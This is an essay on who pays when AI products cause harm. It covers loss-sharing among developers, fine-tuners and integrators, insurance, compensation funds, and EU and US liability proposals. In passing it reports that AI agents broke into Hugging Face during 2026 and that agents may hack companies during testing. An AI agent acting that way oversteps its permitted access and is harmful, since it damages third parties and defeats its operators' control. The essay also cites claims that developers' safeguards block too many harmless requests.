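Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a $300 electricity bill, and it sends $3,000 to the wrong account. The bank says the customer shared the login, and the developer points to its terms. OpenAI's terms for its agents, for example, state: "You are responsible for transactions made on your behalf." American law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers, but a transfer usually counts as authorised if the customer gave the login to the person who made it and hadn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Whether software counts as a person here is unsettled. The EU's product liability rules wouldn't help the customer, because they don't cover purely financial losses.

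There may be no recourse in such a case, because no firm has paid anything it could recover from another. That could change, as Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Regulators are also reportedly looking at whether banks' liability policies for agents are unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026). An agreement between banks and developers would help customers most if it required one of the two to refund them first and divide the cost with the other afterwards.

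### The hospital example in figures

In the hospital example, suppose the patient's damages are €400,000 and all three firms are liable. A court assigns 50% to the integrator for failing to monitor its alerts, 30% to the fine-tuner for never repeating its tests, and 20% to the developer for announcing the update too late. The integrator has already paid the patient the full €400,000.

If all three firms are solvent, the integrator recovers €120,000 from the fine-tuner and €80,000 from the developer. If the fine-tuner is insolvent, someone else has to bear that €120,000. The first four rows of the table assume that the patient sued the integrator.

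| Situation | Integrator bears | Fine-tuner bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | €200,000 | €120,000 | €80,000 |
| The fine-tuner is insolvent, and the integrator bears the missing share | €320,000 | €0 | €80,000 |
| The fine-tuner is insolvent, and the other two split the missing share in proportion | About €285,700 | €0 | About €114,300 |
| The fine-tuner is insolvent, and a contract caps what the developer owes the integrator at €50,000 | €350,000 | €0 | €50,000 |
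| As in the previous row, but the patient sued the developer and the cap protects both firms | €50,000 | €0 | €350,000 |

Under a proportional split, the integrator and the developer divide the €400,000 in proportion to their own shares of 50% and 20%, so the integrator bears five sevenths and the developer two sevenths. German, French and Italian law would produce roughly this result. The developer pays about €34,300 more than its own share, although it had nothing to do with the fine-tuner's insolvency. But the integrator may not have caused the insolvency either, and it would be arbitrary to make one firm bear the whole loss just because the patient happened to sue it. The integrator did choose the fine-tuner, which is a reasonable argument for giving it the larger part.

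With the €50,000 cap, the national rule on insolvency makes no difference, because the developer would owe more than the cap under either rule (€80,000 under one and about €114,300 under the other). The integrator bears 87.5% of the cost, although it was 50% responsible for the injury.

The last row shows the effect of a cap that limits both sides' liability, as Anthropic's does. The patient isn't bound by the cap, so they can collect the full €400,000 from the developer. The developer can then recover only €50,000 from the integrator, unless the integrator's indemnity for claims about its inputs applies. Under a mutual cap, the patient's choice of defendant can therefore affect how the two firms split the loss more than their responsibility does. Patients will often sue the integrator because its name is on the product, so the cap will usually favour the developer.

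If the integrator had waived recourse against a solvent fine-tuner under Article 12(2), it would lose the same €120,000 as it would if the fine-tuner were insolvent. It would also have a weaker case for making the developer share the loss, because it had given up the money voluntarily.

In an actual insolvency, the integrator might still receive a small payment as one of the fine-tuner's creditors. If creditors got 5% of what they were owed, the integrator would recover €6,000. A liability policy the fine-tuner bought before it failed could pay far more.

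### Will insurers pay?

For years, many business liability policies didn't mention AI, so a firm could argue that its ordinary policy covered harm from an AI product. Some insurers are now moving to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, including one specifically for products. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use or development of AI, for use in several kinds of professional and management liability policies.

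These exclusions are optional, and European insurers often use their own wording, so many integrators will still have cover. But if an integrator's only product relies on a language model, a general liability policy with such a clause could cover little beyond accidents in its office. Medical device law requires the maker of the ward product to have sufficient financial cover for its potential liability. If its usual insurer excludes AI, the maker will need a specialist policy or enough money of its own.

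Insurers have good reason to be careful, because one faulty model can cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 500 integrators, each with a 1% chance per year of a €400,000 claim. It expects five claims a year, or €2 million. If the claims are independent, a year with more than 15 should occur less than once in 10,000 years. But if 200 of the integrators use the same model, and one bad update injures a patient at each, the insurer owes €80 million. Cen and colleagues' map of the supply chain suggests that this kind of shared dependence is common.

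Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by an AI system performing worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits.

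An insurance policy based on expected performance would be useful if an update raised the ward product's miss rate from a documented 8% to 15%. It would be less useful if the product had always missed 15% of deteriorating patients, because its performance would not have fallen. The injured patient could have an equally good claim in either case. An integrator therefore needs to check whether a policy covers liability to patients or only a drop in performance, and whether it still applies when someone else's update caused the drop.

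An insurer that pays a claim normally takes over its customer's right of recourse, so many disputes about shares of the cost will be between insurers. This could help a small integrator, whose insurer can afford to sue a large developer. But the insurer gets only the rights its customer had. If the integrator accepted a €50,000 cap or waived recourse against the fine-tuner, its insurer is normally bound by that too. An insurer that learns of such terms beforehand might charge more or refuse cover.

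### Compensation funds

Article 8(5) of the directive allows, but does not require, member states to help injured people who can't get compensation because no firm is liable under the directive, or because the liable firms are insolvent or no longer exist. Member states may use existing national compensation schemes for particular sectors or create new ones, preferably without public money.

With the figures above, such a fund would pay nothing, because the patient has already received €400,000 and the article doesn't help an integrator that can't recover the fine-tuner's share. The fund would matter if the only defect was an unsuitable alert threshold and the integrator was insolvent and uninsured. The developer and the fine-tuner would then owe nothing, so the patient would have no solvent firm to claim from.

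Some countries already have schemes that could cover part of this gap. Sweden's patient insurance, for example, compensates certain injuries from faulty medical equipment without requiring proof of negligence, so a patient there might never need to sue the integrator. Someone injured by a health app at home would be less likely to be covered by such a scheme, because patient insurance is tied to health care.

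Using private money, as the directive prefers, would avoid the outcome in the Horizon case, where taxpayers have provided most of the redress. A levy on firms or their insurers could pay for a fund, as it does in many countries for victims of uninsured drivers. A flat levy would charge careful firms for the failures of careless ones, so the fund would need to vary the levy with each firm's record or recover money from those responsible. The directive makes recovery possible because someone who takes over an injured person's rights under national law can also bring the claim. But if the integrator is insolvent, the fund would have as much trouble collecting as the patient. Proposed industry-wide AI funds would go further, paying even when a liable firm is solvent.

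## Should the duties fall on one firm or be shared?

Some reformers would hold the user of an AI system responsible first, while others would start with the model's developer. Others would make one firm pay and let it recover money from the rest, make all the firms liable at once, or have the whole industry pay into a fund. They mostly appeal to the same six criteria: control over the risk, knowledge of it, the cost of preventing it, ability to pay, profit, and closeness to the injured person.

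### Six criteria, several answers

In the hospital example, suppose the developer's update made the model misread a common ward abbreviation, so the ward-alert product missed a deteriorating patient.

| Criterion | Who best meets it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Developer | Only the developer can repair the model or bring back the old version |
| Knowledge | Nobody fully | The developer knows what it changed, the integrator can see alerts falling, and the hospital knows its own shorthand |
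| Lowest cost of prevention | Probably the integrator | It can test each update on stored ward notes |
| Ability to pay | Developer | It is usually much the largest firm |
| Profit | Integrator or developer | The integrator earns more from this product, the developer more from the model |
| Closeness to the patient | Hospital | The patient knows the hospital, which also has the notes |

A different fault would change some of these answers. If the integrator had never reset the alert threshold, it would have had the control and most of the knowledge, but the developer would still be the richest firm.

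The cheapest way to prevent a fault also depends on how many products the fault would affect. Suppose an integrator can test a model update on its own product for €20,000, while the developer would need €1 million to test it across medical uses. For one product, the integrator's test is far cheaper. But if 100 medical products use the model, their makers would spend €2 million in total, twice what the developer would.

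The criteria also matter more for some parts of redress than for others. Control is essential for correction, because a firm can't repair a model it can't change. Closeness is a good reason to make the hospital explain what happened. Ability to pay matters for compensation but is a poor reason to put a firm in charge of an investigation. People who agree about the facts may name different firms because they have different duties in mind. Most of the proposals cover only compensation.

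### Should the user answer first?

In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, proposes a presumption that users are liable for what they prompt an AI system to produce. The presumption would no longer hold where the developer was clearly at fault, for example if it had deliberately designed a product for wrongdoing.

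The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. If someone uses a chatbot to write fraudulent letters, the fraudster is the obvious person to punish, and a16z argues that penalising the fraud prevents it more directly than regulating everyone who builds chatbots. Developers that had to pay for every misuse might block whole categories of harmless requests. They might also stop releasing open models, because they can't control what people do with them afterwards.

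The obvious objection is that users can't change a model's weights or interface. The guide concedes this but replies that the developer's safeguards would often be too broad and make the tool less valuable for everyone else. That is a reasonable answer when the user is the wrongdoer, but it doesn't help much with the ward alert, where a nurse entered accurate notes and the software failed. In such cases, the argument for starting further down the chain has to be that the hospital chose the product and sees its results. Outsourcing law keeps banks responsible for similar reasons.

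The firm has a clear financial interest in the liability rules. It says its funds run for 10 to 20 years, so it would lose money if unsafe products destroyed public trust in AI. But it also wants caps on damages, a deadline for claims that runs from a product's release, and quicker ways to dismiss weak lawsuits, all of which would save money for the companies it invests in. This interest doesn't refute the argument about overcautious developers, although the guide includes no measurements of how large that effect would be.

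### Should the developer answer for what only it can fix?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, would instead start with the developers. In *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, Fernandez (2023) argued on its behalf for strict liability for general-purpose AI. One reason is that an injured person can't realistically prove carelessness in a system that even specialists struggle to explain. Another is that judges have no accepted standard for how much care such a system requires. A third is that developers use disclaimers to pass the risk to downstream firms without giving them the information to manage it.

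The Future of Life Institute's more recent proposal is much narrower. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, whereas the 2023 position started at 10²³. A harm counts as catastrophic if it involves at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

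The bill would count together all deaths and injuries that one developer's models caused over twelve months. A fault that killed one patient in each of 100 hospitals could therefore make the developer strictly liable, though the first families to sue might not know about the others. Independent hospitals and integrators would face no liability under the bill, but ordinary negligence and product liability law would still apply to them. The bill would also void any contract term that requires a customer to indemnify the developer for liability under the bill.

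Critics say that strict liability would hold back innovation. The Institute for Law & AI replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be worth releasing. This holds only if developers earn enough of the value their models create, which Ramakrishnan doubts. If a model creates €10 billion of benefits and €1 billion of harm, but its developer earns only €800 million after costs, strict liability could keep a valuable model off the market.

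OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would do nearly the opposite of the model bill. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), it would protect developers from liability for critical harms if they did not act intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Its thresholds include 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage, so it covers much the same disasters as the model bill. After an accident that no reasonable care could have prevented, the developer would owe full compensation under the model bill but nothing under SB 3444.

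### How a rule for one firm can weaken another's efforts

A duty on one firm may change what the others do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, examine this with a mathematical model of a developer and a specialist, meaning a downstream firm that adapts the developer's technology. The events happen in a fixed order:

1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
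2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how much safety to build in.
4. The specialist sees that choice and decides how much to add. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.
5. The product earns revenue, and a safer product earns more.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue equals the final safety level, *s*. Let *d* be the developer's contribution, and suppose the firms split the revenue equally. Each firm's cost is the square of what it contributes:

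Developer's profit = ½*s* − *d*²

Specialist's profit = ½*s* − (*s* − *d*)²

Without regulation, each firm adds safety until the cost of adding a little more equals the revenue it would bring in, which happens at a safety level of 0.25. The product's safety level is then 0.50, and each firm earns about 0.19.

Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver a safety level of 0.49. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.49, but it still makes a tiny profit, so it stays. The developer earns 0.245 without spending anything, which is more than it earned before, so it stops investing. The final product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

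| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

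With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe. A minimum of 0.38 would cut safety by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by doing nothing. A minimum above 0.50 improves safety, but the developer still leaves most of the work to the specialist.

The last row shows why rules for both firms can work better. Both firms would earn more if both invested more, but without a rule, the specialist would save money by cutting back once the developer had invested. A minimum for each firm prevents that. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version, there is always some minimum for the specialist alone that backfires, unless one firm takes all the revenue. In a larger example with three specialists, where firms also invest in performance, regulating only the specialists made two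 of the three products less safe.

The result assumes that customers pay more for safer products, both firms obey the rules, and the developer can predict how the specialist will respond. It also assumes that the specialist can make up for any safety the developer leaves out. An integrator can often do that by adding a filter, but it can't easily teach a rented model to read ward shorthand. If the specialist can't make up the difference, it can't meet the standard, and the developer loses its share of the revenue too. The developer would then have a reason to keep investing in safety.

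*Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer's article in Fast Company Middle East, acknowledges that the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. A "weak" rule here is one that requires no more safety than the firms would have reached anyway, so the model is not an argument against strict rules for deployers. The model also doesn't apply neatly to the AI Act, which regulates both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. But it is a good reason to be suspicious of a proposal that regulates only the downstream firm and assumes that the developer will behave as before.

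### One firm pays first

An injured patient cares more about having someone to sue than about whether duties are divided correctly between firms. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* describes a study published by the Parliament in July 2025. The study found that neither the revised Product Liability Directive nor the proposed AI Liability Directive dealt adequately with the risks of high-risk AI. It recommended a separate strict liability regime in which a single responsible operator would compensate the injured person and then recover money from the other firms.

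Assigning the duties to one firm would save a patient from working out which firm caused the fault. The loss would also be easier to insure, because one policy could cover all of it instead of three insurers each covering a possible share. Product liability law already comes close to this for physical injuries. A separate regime would go further if the patient no longer had to prove a defect, or if it covered losses that the product liability directive leaves out.

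However, the chosen firm may be a small company that can neither pay the patient nor recover anything from a large developer. Lawmakers could require insurance and limit the contract terms that restrict recourse. Otherwise, the rule would help patients only while the responsible firm stayed solvent, and developers would have little reason to change anything. A regime could also drop recourse and free the other firms from liability altogether, which would be cheaper to run but would remove even that small incentive for developers.

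As the Post Office scandal showed, the firm that must pay also shouldn't be the only one that investigates.

### Everyone is liable together

The Future of Life Institute's second model bill (2026) covers ordinary injuries as well as disasters. In *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), the Institute complains that developers dispute whether American product liability law applies to their models. The bill would treat frontier models as products and authorise joint and several liability among the parties in the value chain. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else had substantially altered the model.

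a16z objects that joint liability could make a start-up pay an enormous judgment for harm it only partly caused. It wants several liability instead, under which each firm pays no more than its own share.

With damages of €400,000, as in the earlier example, a patient would receive only €280,000 if each firm owed just its own share and the fine-tuner, which owed 30%, was insolvent. Under joint liability, the integrator and the developer would have to cover the other €120,000. Making a small integrator pay for another firm's failure is unfair, but it is hard to see why the patient, who chose none of these firms, should pay instead. A better way to protect start-ups would be to ensure they can recover the extra amount from larger firms, or to limit joint liability to firms above a certain size.

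In a report for Mozilla, Botero Arcila recommends that lawmakers make three choices in order: whether liability requires fault, how to divide it along the chain, and how to deal with the gap in information between claimants and companies. The report's default, shared liability for fault, burdens careful firms less than strict liability does. But it depends heavily on the third choice, because a patient who can't find out what the developer did gets very little from a rule that makes careless developers liable.

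Once several firms are liable, they still have to agree on shares. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, suggests dividing them according to what each firm intended and could foresee. Hilbert distinguishes between choosing what a system optimises, training it, deploying it, prompting it and supervising it afterwards. A developer is like the maker of a die, who chooses the number of sides and how well balanced it is, but not the result of any particular throw. Similarly, a developer that didn't intend a particular mistake may still be responsible for releasing a model that makes such mistakes at a predictable rate.

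That is a useful reply to a developer that calls its model's behaviour unpredictable, but it is less useful to a judge deciding how much each firm should pay. In the hospital example, the developer deliberately updated the model, the integrator deliberately set the alert threshold, and both could have foreseen trouble. Two sensible judges might both split the cost 60/40 but disagree about which firm should pay more.

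### An industry fund for untraceable harm

Sometimes nobody can establish which firm caused an injury, perhaps because the developer has deleted the old version of a model. Hilbert proposes borrowing from three American schemes:

- **Environmental superfund law** makes polluters pay for cleaning up contaminated sites and puts the burden on each of them to dispute its share.
- **The vaccine injury fund** collects a tax on every dose and uses presumptions about which injuries a vaccine caused. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding on the cause.
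- **The nuclear insurance pool** requires all operators to contribute to a common fund.

Only the second and third of these would compensate a patient when no firm is shown to be at fault. The superfund rule in effect shifts the burden of proof to the firms, and it may be the most useful of the three for supply chains. In the hospital example, the developer, the fine-tuner and the integrator have the records that the patient lacks, and each would have to produce evidence to reduce its share.

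A vaccine-style fund needs a list of qualifying injuries. Writing one is manageable for a few vaccines but very difficult for AI, whose harms range from missed diagnoses to stolen savings. A fund for one sector, such as hospital software, would be more realistic. It could pay a patient who proves that a product missed clear warning signs and that treatment came late, without anyone having to decide whether the model or the threshold was to blame.

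Such a fund could also make people less likely to look for the cause. If the patient receives money and no firm faces a claim, the fault may stay in the product. The fund would therefore need the power to demand records, order an investigation and recover money from any firm it finds responsible. With those powers, it might investigate better than an individual patient, because it would receive claims from many hospitals.

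Other proposals concern disasters too large for any one company to pay for. An essay on Lawfare compares such disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion in damage. A firm that can't pay more than it owns has less reason to worry about harm beyond that amount, and the victims bear the rest. If the leading developers shared the unpaid part, they would have a reason to watch each other's safety practices. But a careful developer would be paying for harm caused by a rival it can't control, so it would need some right to inspect that rival or some say in the rules.

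Tech Policy Press' *Building an AI Superfund* would instead make developers repay governments for some of the public money spent on recovering from AI-related harm, such as an increase in cyberattacks. It follows climate laws that charge fossil fuel companies for the costs of climate change. The comparison is weak for setting each developer's share, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas one model may help with thousands of attacks and another of the same size with none. The essay itself calls it a big assumption that investigators could trace a meaningful part of the attacks to AI.

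### The EU directive that never became law

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, alongside a revision of product liability law that was meant to cover different claims. The directive would have helped people who sued under national fault rules, which can cover harms such as discrimination.

As Fernandez explains, the proposal left most of liability law to the member states and changed two points about evidence. Courts could order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a firm had breached a duty of care, a court could also presume that the breach led to the system's harmful output or its failure to produce an output. The firm could then try to disprove the link.

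Suppose a recruitment tool rejected a qualified applicant. If the applicant proved that the vendor had ignored a legal duty to check its training data, the court could have presumed that this failure led to the rejection. The applicant would still have had to show that national law compensates for a lost job opportunity. Fernandez thought this was too weak and wanted strict liability for general-purpose systems. For other high-risk systems, the firm would have had to prove that it was not at fault.

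In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it did so later that year. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers physical injury, had already become law, so the EU dropped only the half that might have helped the rejected applicant.

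The question came up again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October, Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist vice-president from Malta, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the AI Act amendments, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

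The division doesn't entirely follow party lines. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute includes Axel Voss, a centre-right German MEP, among those who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

Kokalari's point is a fair objection to new safety duties, particularly since some existing ones don't yet apply. It doesn't address compensation, because the AI Act gives injured people no right to damages. The product liability rules already treat AI like an exploding phone charger when someone gets hurt, so Van Sparrentak's comparison of the two doesn't show a gap in the law. The gaps are in other losses, such as lost jobs and savings, and in harm to companies, such as one that an AI agent hacks during testing.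 Reviving the old directive would help with some of these losses by making fault easier to prove, but it wouldn't make anyone liable without fault.

### Bills in the US Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in autumn 2025. The bill would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product, and strictly liable for harm from an unreasonably dangerous defect. It covers financial and reputational injury as well as physical harm, which makes it much wider than the EU's product liability rules.

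A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be held liable in its place. Once a solvent developer is in the case, the court would have to dismiss a deployer that did nothing wrong. A deployer that has paid for the developer's failure could recover that money and its legal costs from the developer.

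This is a sensible compromise between protecting the injured person and protecting a blameless deployer. The bill would also make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable in contracts between developers and deployers, which would threaten the caps that many developers use. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

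The wording is less clear where both firms are at fault. Each would be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Liability for a portion is several, not joint, so a court would have to decide which the drafters meant. The bill also assumes one developer and one deployer. In the hospital example, the model's developer, the fine-tuner and the integrator might all count as developers, and the bill has no rule for dividing the cost among them.

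The SAFE AI Act is mainly a safety bill. Two Democrats and one Republican in the House released an outline on 19 November, under which states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the discussion draft that followed would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

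That liability clause suits a case where an agent breaks into another company's computers. It may not help the patient in the hospital example, because a missed alert is a failure to act, and the patient's own hospital was using the product.

Other proposals are at an equally early stage. The CLAIM Act, a draft by House Democrat Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft from September would give AI firms a duty of care but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If that draft replaced a strict state rule with a vague federal duty, some injured people could be worse off.

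None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of the AI LEAD Act will probably have to reintroduce it.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Some of these arguments rest on predictions that researchers could test, such as that developers do less when only downstream firms have duties. Researchers could record how many tests developers run for medical or hiring uses, and how much they tell their customers, before and after the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect. A fall would support Laufer and colleagues. But developers have their own duties under the Act, so the comparison would need uses that the high-risk rules don't cover.

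Europe will also provide evidence on whether strict liability discourages useful products, because the rules will differ between Northern Ireland and the rest of the United Kingdom, and between Finland and Germany. If medical AI products reach the stricter places later, cost more there or never arrive, that will strengthen the argument that strict liability hinders innovation. But small markets are poor tests, because a company may skip Finland for reasons unrelated to liability.

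Experiments could show which firm can prevent a fault most cheaply. Researchers could take 50 known faults in AI products, ask developers and integrators to fix each one independently, and compare the cost, the number of remaining errors and the harmless uses each fix blocks. This would test a16z's claim that developers' safeguards are too broad. The results will probably differ between a model that invents facts and one that misreads the shorthand used in a single hospital ward.

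The case for a fund depends on how often injured people go unpaid because a firm is insolvent or because nobody can trace the cause. Courts and insurers could count such cases. They could also record how often integrators recover money from developers, although this is harder to find out because so many of these disputes go to private arbitration. If integrators usually recover the money, making one firm pay first is much less unfair than it looks.

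No study can show who should bear the loss when a patient is injured even though every firm took reasonable care. Supporters of strict liability think the firms should pay because they chose to run the risk and earned money from it. Supporters of negligence think a firm that did nothing wrong owes nothing, even if the patient must rely on public insurance or receives no compensation.
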